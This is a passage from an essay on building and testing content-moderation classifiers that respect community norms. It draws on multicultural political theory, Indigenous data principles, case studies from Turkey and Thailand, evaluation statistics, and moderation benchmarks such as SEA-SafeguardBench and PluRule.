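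The blocked accounts included those of the LGBTQ organisation Kaos GL, the Federation of Women's Associations and İFÖD, which had been counting the blocking orders. These groups would have disputed the standard. If a company collected Turkish posts next year to learn the local norms, it would find fewer objections to those norms and might wrongly conclude that people agreed with them.

### Insulting the Thai monarchy

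Thailand punishes insults to royalty with three to 15 years in prison for each offence. Many Thais revere the monarchy and regard such insults as harmful, so the law has a better claim to reflect local feeling than a company's own rules.

But it is hard to find out how many Thais agree with the law. Someone who tells a pollster that an insult to the king was fair may be breaking it, and so may an annotator who explains why they labelled such a post "acceptable". Thai annotators' labels would therefore be especially unreliable on a subject where the operator most needs to know what people think.

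During Thailand's pro-democracy protests of 2020, ASPI compared hashtags about the monarchy on TikTok. "Long live the King" had millions of views. "Why do we need a king", which had been the top trend on Thai Twitter in March, had 11 videos in late August and seven in early September. Princess Sirivannavari's name as a hashtag led to unrelated videos, although people on other platforms mostly used it for news and praise.

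TikTok answered that users could easily find the Thai phrases or that nobody seemed to have used them. A low count could mean that few people had posted. The block on the princess's name is harder to explain, since it removed compliments along with any insults. A company that fears prosecution has reason to block too much, and a classifier with a low threshold would also block too much, and do so faster.

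### Protecting a culture without trapping its members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka accepts that culture matters but limits what a group may do in the name of culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, people depend on their culture for self-respect and find it very hard to give up. Minorities are more likely than the majority to lose access to theirs, so equality entitles them to special protection.

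In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of outsiders, from internal restrictions, which a group uses against its own members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Québec's limits on the use of English as an example of a right that restricts outsiders. Its example of a rule that restricts members comes from a Pueblo people in the United States, who excluded the children of women who married outside the group. Julia Martinez sued because the rule excluded her children, but in 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear the case.

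Kymlicka supports many external protections and objects to internal restrictions, but is reluctant to let a state force liberal rules on a self-governing people. A platform has an easier choice than a state, because declining to run a classifier that deletes women's complaints about a membership rule forces nothing on anyone. Kymlicka's argument gives no special protection to the Turkish majority, whose culture is in no danger of disappearing.

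The same rule can protect a community from outsiders and restrict its own members. Suppose a Chakma group bans posts that mock its elders. The rule protects the elders from mockery by a Bengali user, but it also stops a young woman in the group from making fun of the same men. A classifier would need a register of who is Chakma to tell the two posts apart, and the group may fear that register more than the mockery.

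The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought such restrictions were more common than defenders of group rights admitted. Her *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* describes a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. Much of the control over women happens at home, so a theory that covers only open restrictions leaves it out. Okin wanted women, especially young women, to take a full part in any negotiation over group rights. For a classifier, that would mean involving them before anyone approves its policy.

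A reviewer in Times Higher Education accuses Okin of wanting minorities to conform to "Anglo" norms. The accusation is fair if a Western company uses her argument to decide what other women should find oppressive. Okin was also writing mainly about practices such as child marriage and polygamy, which The Hedgehog Review's *Women and Moral Diversity* lists among the examples. Defending polygamy in a post differs from practising it, and some of its defenders are women. Okin's argument is a good reason to protect a woman who criticises polygamy, but it does little to justify deleting another woman's defence of it.

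The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposes dividing authority so that neither the group nor the state controls a whole dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this proposal "transformative accommodation". In a divorce, for example, a religious court might decide whether the marriage has ended, while a state court divides the property. If one authority fails a person, that person can turn to the other at set points. This gives leaders who want to keep their members a reason to treat them better.

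A community panel could decide whether a post broke the community's rules, while the platform set the penalty and heard appeals. If the panel found that a member had insulted an elder, the platform could limit the penalty to hiding the post in the group's own forum. The member would keep their account and could publish the criticism elsewhere.

However, such an appeal can hurt the person who makes it. A woman who appeals to an American company against her own community's panel may find that her relatives stop speaking to her. The chapter on *Multiculturalism* makes a similar point about the right to leave, since people who leave can lose part of their identity and sense of belonging. It describes the political theorist Anne Phillips's answer, which is to add a right to a voice inside the group. An operator could require that members be able to vote on the policy and propose changes, though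 a vote alone won't help a minority that always loses.

### Participatory parity

Nancy Fraser, an American political philosopher, offers a standard of justice that doesn't depend on a group's culture. She considers social arrangements just if they let people take part in social life as equals, which she calls participatory parity. This requires that people have both enough resources and enough respect.

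Some of the cases above are easy to judge by this standard. TikTok's rules for Turkey banned kissing by gay couples but not by straight ones, so they failed it regardless of what most Turks think of kissing. A platform that let Thais write "Long live the King" but blocked "Why do we need a king" would also fail, because only one side could take part in the argument. A ban on all kissing is harder to judge, because it would treat gay and straight couples alike.

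In 2025 the idea entered the debate about automated moderation. Under this approach, a classifier should be designed to promote equal participation instead of politeness. It would account for who is speaking and how much power they have, so a migrant who swears at a politician would get more latitude than a politician's supporter who swears at migrants. This could correct the tendency of toxicity classifiers to penalise angry language and miss hostility expressed politely.

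A program applying participatory parity would have to know or guess who belongs to a disadvantaged group. People could pretend to belong, and guesses would often be wrong. In Turkey, even an accurate list of gay users would be dangerous. People also disagree about who is disadvantaged. Afrikaners are a small minority in South Africa but are richer than average, so both AfriForum and Malema's supporters could claim extra latitude in the dispute over "Dubul' ibhunu". Participatory parity is most useful for checking written rules for unequal treatment, which requires no information about individual users.

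### Article 34 and human rights

Article 34 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, recognises Indigenous peoples' right to maintain and develop their institutions, customs and, where they have them, legal systems, but only "in accordance with international human rights standards". Article 44 guarantees the Declaration's rights equally to Indigenous men and women.

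A community could therefore cite Article 34 to support a classifier that applied its own protocols on sacred material or the names of the dead, but could not properly cite it for one that deleted women's criticism of male leaders. The article is less clear about cases in between, such as a rule against naming a dead singer. That rule restricts speech, so someone would have to decide whether a family's grief justified it under the human rights tests, for how long, and for which readers. A limit that applied only in the community's own forum during the mourning would be much easier to defend than a worldwide ban.

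The final clause protects Indigenous people from their own authorities, as similar limits protect everyone else. Some Indigenous people may object that it subjects their law to standards that mostly came from states, but human rights law binds states as well, and Indigenous representatives spent many years negotiating the Declaration. Enforcement is the weaker point, because the Declaration is not a binding treaty and platforms can ignore it. Janke and colleagues note that even the Wikimedia Foundation's human rights policy, which names several UN instruments, omits the Declaration.

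### Consent and the right to refuse

Authority to apply a tradition doesn't give a developer permission to copy it. Janke and colleagues describe an elder who tells a sacred story to a linguist. The linguist writes it down and so owns the copyright. Seventy years after the linguist's death, anyone may legally use the text, although doing so breaches the community's protocols and could cause great harm. A developer who checked only whether the copyright had expired would think the story was safe to train on.

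Janke and colleagues recommend free, prior and informed consent as the standard. People must have enough information and time to decide, and should be paid for their work. Consent is also a continuing negotiation, which is hard to accommodate in a classifier. A community can quickly withdraw a clause from a written policy, but its stories may still influence a model already trained on them. A developer should therefore explain this before asking for consent, or use the material only in a form that the community can remove.

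In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles for Indigenous data. They supplement the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four conditions without the consent of the people it describes. The table gives examples of how CARE applies to a classifier.

| Principle | What a developer might have to do |
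|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Build something the community wants, such as a filter for abuse in its language |
| Authority to control | Let the community decide who uses the examples, and for what |
| Responsibility | Report how the data is used, and help members learn to run the system |
| Ethics | Judge harms and benefits by the community's values, including harm from later uses |

Authority to control includes the authority to refuse. Janke and colleagues advise leaving material out if consent or cultural authority is unclear. A developer who instead asked a language model to approximate the law would be using the tradition without consent, and the result would probably be wrong. Barrowcliffe and Ham report the same problem in art, where a request for an "Aboriginal art work" produces a blend of styles from different peoples.

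A refusal again raises the question of who speaks for the community. Elders might refuse to let a classifier be built on their law, while younger members, who receive most of the abuse online, want one. The elders may have the right to withhold the stories, but that right doesn't extend to leaving the younger members unprotected. The platform can respect the refusal and still remove racist abuse under its ordinary rules. The younger members can also write a policy from their own experience, without drawing on the stories.

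## Checking a classifier against community standards

A community that has agreed to a classifier, or written the policy for one, still has to check whether the classifier follows the community's rules, because good scores on other people's data don't prove that it does.

### New Zealand tweets and American labels

In *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) studied whether hate speech on social media had increased in New Zealand between June 2018 and May 2023. Wong trained a model on about 25,000 labelled tweets from an American study, of which only 5.8% were hate speech. The model was 89% accurate on tweets held back from the same collection, but its macro F1, which weights the hateful, offensive and ordinary classes equally, was only 0.59.

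Wong then ran the model on 10,000 New Zealand tweets from each month. It classified none of them as hate speech, although a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques during that period. It also found no hate speech in a matching American sample, so unfamiliarity with New Zealand can't be the whole explanation.

Wong then trained the model on 50,000 unlabelled New Zealand tweets before training it on the American labels. Macro F1 rose to 0.77, and in a larger local sample the model classified between 486 and 588 tweets a year as hateful. But the words it picked out included "bugger", "digger" and "staggering", which share strings of letters with slurs.

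The improvement from 0.59 to 0.77 was real, but it measured how well the model reproduced the American labels. Nobody had labelled the New Zealand tweets, so the study had no error rate for them. The trend is no more credible, because the yearly count barely changed while the Disinformation Project, a local research group that read posts on several platforms, had reported growing hatred of LGBTQ+ people. A New Zealander would probably have found the problem by reading a hundred of the flagged tweets.

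### Choosing the reference

Testing a classifier against a community's standard requires a reference set of decisions that count as correct under that standard. Such a set has three obvious sources.

| Reference | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels from members | Standards that rest on shared judgement | Precedents that ordinary members don't know |
| Rulings by recognised authorities | Statutes and religious codes | Routine posts, which rarely reach an authority |
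| Upheld appeals | Finding false positives cheaply | Harmful posts that stayed up, and users who never appealed |

A Chakma discussion group could ask members who hadn't drafted its policy to label new posts. A mosque's forum would need a labeler who knows the exceptions to the ban on backbiting. Either group could add upheld appeals to its labeled posts, but a low number of appeals might only mean that users have given up on appealing.

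Labelers should see the whole conversation, even if the classifier doesn't, because the standard applies to the post as others read it. If they had seen only "Will burn tomorrow", they might have mistaken Hamid's exam joke for a threat, and the classifier's error would have counted as a success. They also shouldn't see the classifier's verdict before giving their own.

For a written law, *BabelSafe* (2026) uses a language model to extract specific prohibitions from the official document, in the document's own language. This avoids translation errors, but a lawyer should check the list. Otherwise, the test may only compare one model's reading of the law with another's.

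Community members may disagree along predictable lines. If elders and younger women label the same posts differently, the group should report how well the classifier matches each of them. Combining their labels into a single reference would hide whose judgments the classifier matches more closely.

### How many posts to check

The posts should come from the place where the classifier will run, with their slang, spelling mistakes and mixed languages. Suppose members judge 200 of them acceptable and the classifier flags 20. Its false-positive rate is 10%, but another 200 posts would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is

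√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives about 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 14%. If a second community's rate is 15%, also on 200 posts, the difference could well be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 860 acceptable posts from each community.

False negatives are harder to measure because harmful posts are usually rare. Suppose the classifier flags 500 of a forum's 10,000 posts. Members read 200 of the flagged posts, chosen at random, and find 80 harmful. They also read 400 of the unflagged ones and find 4 harmful. Scaled up to the whole forum, that gives:

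| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 95 | 9,405 |

The classifier wrongly flags about 3% of acceptable posts and misses about 32% of harmful ones. The 32% estimate depends on just four posts, so with sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 55%. The group would have to read many more unflagged posts to narrow that range.

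The classifier's overall accuracy here is 96%, which is lower than the 97% that a program that never flagged anything would score. An operator should therefore report the false positive and false negative rates separately for each community, since a low average error rate can include one group whose jokes are often wrongly removed.

A random sample may also contain few of the posts on which cultures differ. In the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues studied, about 3% to 10% of items were culturally sensitive, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still be about 90% accurate. Members should add a separate set of posts that outsiders tend to misread, and repeat the test from time to time because slang changes.

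### Comparing the classifier with people

Some of the classifier's disagreements with the reference are ones that two community members would also have with each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. In about one case in seven, two moderators had made opposite decisions about the same post or comment.

Almost half of these disputes involved a bot. When a person overruled a bot, it was usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Disputes may be less common elsewhere on Reddit, since the 24 communities had chosen to publish their logs and most were political.

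Language models also did worse where people disagreed. The best of six models, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute. Its score fell to 0.51, about what guessing would achieve, on cases disputed between humans.

A group can account for disagreement among its members by having four of them label the same 300 posts. For each member, it counts how often that member agrees with the majority of the other three, and how often the classifier agrees with that same majority. (The FanarGuard paper makes a similar comparison between its classifier's error, 0.79, and the raters' error, 0.80.) If members match each other 88% of the time and the classifier matches them 86% of the time, a better model would improve agreement only slightly. If members match each other only 65% of the time, they probably need a clearer rule before they need a better model.

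### What ready-made tests leave out

Labelling several hundred posts takes time, so an operator may prefer a benchmark, a test set someone else has built. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, of which 27 concern safety and ten test general language ability. It scores each benchmark on nine features, from 0 (absent) to 2 (systematic).

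Translation from English has been described as the dominant way of producing test data. Only two of the 37 test sets consist entirely of translations, but 25 mix native, translated or machine-written text. MultiJail, a well-known example, translated 315 English prompts into nine languages. Translated prompts tend to be formal, which can make a model look safer than it is. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or Javanese.

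Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 12 apply a Western list of harms as it stands, eight adapt one with local additions, and only seven derive their categories locally. IndoSafety, one of the seven, has categories for supernatural beliefs, regional separatism and misinterpretations of Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy. Local categories need scrutiny too, since a government could use those on separatism and Pancasila against peaceful critics.

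Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure false positives systematically, and seven don't cover them at all. One of the five tested a defensive filter that blocks statistically unusual text, and the filter rejected 87% of harmless questions in Bengali.

Averages across languages can be just as misleading. On a Singaporean benchmark, the classifier WildGuard had an F1 score of 79 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2 in Tamil. But a higher score in one language may reflect more consistent labels rather than a better classifier. In a hate speech competition, the best system did slightly better in Bodo, a small language of north-east India, than in English. The people who labelled the Bodo posts had agreed with one another far more often than those who labelled the English posts.

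Mustafa and Wu's scores are rough. When one of them rescored 12 of the works without seeing the original ratings, only 51% of the scores matched exactly. They were within one point 92% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a three-point scale. The two sets of scores agreed most on local harm categories, so the finding about those categories is among the more reliable.

### Taboos in SEA-SafeguardBench

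One of the more careful attempts to fill these gaps covers seven Southeast Asian countries. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, hired 50 students who spoke the region's languages to write, translate and label 21,640 prompts and responses. The test has three parts:

- **General** items come from existing English benchmarks. Google's software translated them, and the students made them sound natural.
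- **In-the-wild** prompts come in pairs. A student chose a local subject and wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about it.
- **Content-generation** items start from lists of things people shouldn't do in each country. The prompts ask a model to encourage the act, explain how to do it, or present it as good behaviour.

The guidelines for harmful in-the-wild prompts start with a "taboo" category, which covers encouraging anything a country considers off limits "by law or culture". The other 14 categories are mostly familiar ones such as violent crime and fraud. The taboo category covers harms that American lists omit, but it combines legal and cultural standards. Tasawong and colleagues note that criticising Thailand's royal family, unlike insulting it, is lawful but strikes some Thais as inappropriate. An operator therefore couldn't tell from a good score on taboos whether a classifier applies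 Thai law or Thai cultural norms.

Four students labelled each content-generation item as safe, sensitive or harmful, and items without a clear majority were also labelled sensitive. Just over half of the prompts received that label. Existing classifiers have no "sensitive" category, so the team counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. This is a reasonable policy for a chatbot, which can answer a delicate question with care, but it was the researchers' choice and not a Thai or Filipino standard.

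The scores below are for prompts in Southeast Asian languages, and 100 again means that every harmful prompt ranked above every safe one. The second column shows roughly what random scores would achieve, calculated from the share of harmful prompts.

| Part of the test | Random | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| In the wild | 50 | 98.1 | 84.7 |
| Content generation | 22 | 59.7 | 32.4 |

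Across all the classifiers, scores were about 36 points lower for content-generation prompts than for general ones. Tasawong and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers lack cultural knowledge, but part of the drop occurs because this measure falls when fewer items are harmful. The comparison for responses, where scores dropped by about 21 points, is fairer because random scoring would yield about 42 on the general part and 39 on the content-generation part. However, about 85% of the content-generation responses that counted as harmful were ones the students had labelled only sensitive.

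The team also found that two popular classifiers did best with a threshold of around 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. An operator who tested only the default threshold could reject a classifier that just needed a lower one. The operator should choose the threshold on one set of labelled posts and test it on another.

Asking a model to consider local norms helped only if it had already learned them. On content-generation prompts in Southeast Asian languages, the instruction raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on a lot of text from the region, by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5.

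### Hidden meanings in images

A picture that looks ordinary to most people can insult those who know its history. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, November 2026) contains 10,709 descriptions of such images, written as prompts for image generators. The prompts cover six regions and ten kinds of harm, including hate, mockery and religious offence.

Each hidden meaning had to appear in at least two independent sources, such as Indian court cases about caste insults or German catalogues of far-right codes. Two student researchers per region, at least one of them a native speaker, checked each meaning. A language model then wrote the prompts, and a native speaker confirmed that each one was harmful in its region.

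Jang and colleagues had one language model score every prompt for harm from 0 to 10. The model scored each prompt once without cultural instructions and six times in the role of an anthropologist from a given region, with a summary of that region's history and norms. Scores averaged 7.74 when the anthropologist was from the relevant region and 6.92 without cultural instructions. The gap disappeared on 2,648 prompts that would be harmful anywhere.

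The team also tested whether the role simply made the model more suspicious. On East Asian prompts, the East Asian judge gave a score of 7.67 with the summary for its own region, 7.45 with no summary and 7.16 with the one for Europe, so the specific knowledge in the summary evidently mattered. The gap may be larger in practice, because the team told every judge which kind of harm to look for.

These judges are still models playing a role. Their scores show that cultural information changes a model's verdict, but not whether the verdict matches what people in the region think. The benchmark's prompts are all in English, and it doesn't cover Africa. Every prompt is harmful by design, so the benchmark can't measure false positives, and a judge that treated every harmless hand gesture as an insult could still score well.

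### Thousands of rules from Reddit

Reddit's volunteer moderators often reply to a comment to explain which rule it broke. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses these replies to test whether a model can apply rules that communities wrote. The test contains 13,371 violations from 1,989 communities and covers 2,885 different rules.

The team used software to match moderators' replies to each community's written rules, and a language model removed doubtful matches. People checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 96. The team then paired every violation with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had replied to. A model receives each comment separately, along with the community's full list of rules, and must pick the broken rule or answer "no rules broken".

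In one example, one Santa Monica resident told another, "You must work for Dell", and called someone a "right wing a-hole". The moderators had cited a local rule against accusing people of being paid shills, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users. The test counts that as an error, although the comment seems to break both rules.

GPT-5.2 was right 57.7% of the time at best. It did well on rules about civility (69%) but badly on rules about relevance (44%) and low-effort comments (43%), where a newcomer would also struggle. Kachwala and colleagues call the overall result only slightly better than that of a program that always answers "no rules broken", which scores 50%. That comparison is harsh, because such a program never catches a violation, while GPT-5.2 named the exact rule broken in 43% of violations.

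In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) ran PluRule on two newer models, Jev and Laya, in October 2026. These models take instructions as a language model does, but return a choice with a probability instead of written text. In some runs, the input also included the five most similar past decisions from the same community.

| Model and information | Correct overall | Violations with the right rule named | Acceptable comments passed |
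|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, rules and discussion | 57.7% | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| Jev, rules | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

The classifier in the last row has the best overall score (first column), but it misses more violations than any other except the program that never flags anything. A community that chose its classifier by that score would get one that misses most violations.

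Past decisions helped more in communities that had many of them. In the six communities with the most data, adding past decisions to the written rules raised the share of violations that Jev identified correctly from 37% to 62%. Laya gained little and stayed far behind. *Asking For It* (2025) also reports progress with small models trained on moderation records, including in communities outside their training data. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so newer models may well do better.

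PluRule's reference labels have faults that would lower even a perfect moderator's score. Some of the comments labeled "acceptable" may be violations that nobody noticed. The moderation decisions date from before March 2023, but the rules are those in force in November 2025. Communities that remove posts without explanation hardly appear in the data.

The army clause example showed that a classifier can give the right label without applying the rule. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) therefore tests the steps of a decision separately, on 2,166 cases that combine text and images. Models were especially weak at judging whether they had enough evidence and at changing their answer when given missing context. *GMP* (2026) includes rulesets that permit something a model would normally flag, so the correct answer is "safe". A community whose banter looks abusive to outsiders could write a few such tests for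 itself.

### A faithful classifier and an unjust rule

Suppose TikTok had trained a classifier on its 2019 rules for Turkey and tested it against the decisions of moderators who knew those rules well. The classifier might have matched the moderators almost perfectly, flagging videos of gay couples holding hands and passing similar videos of straight couples. That result would show that the classifier applied the rules faithfully, but not that the gay couples had done anything wrong, because the test counts every departure from the rules as an error. A more accurate classifier would have been worse for those couples, and labels from a thousand more annotators wouldn't have changed that.

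Testing a classifier can give a community evidence for debating its own rules. Suppose a group bans posts that mock its elders, and its members read 200 posts that the classifier has flagged. If 150 are complaints by young women about how the elders run the group, the classifier may be applying the rule as written, and the members can decide whether that is the rule they want.
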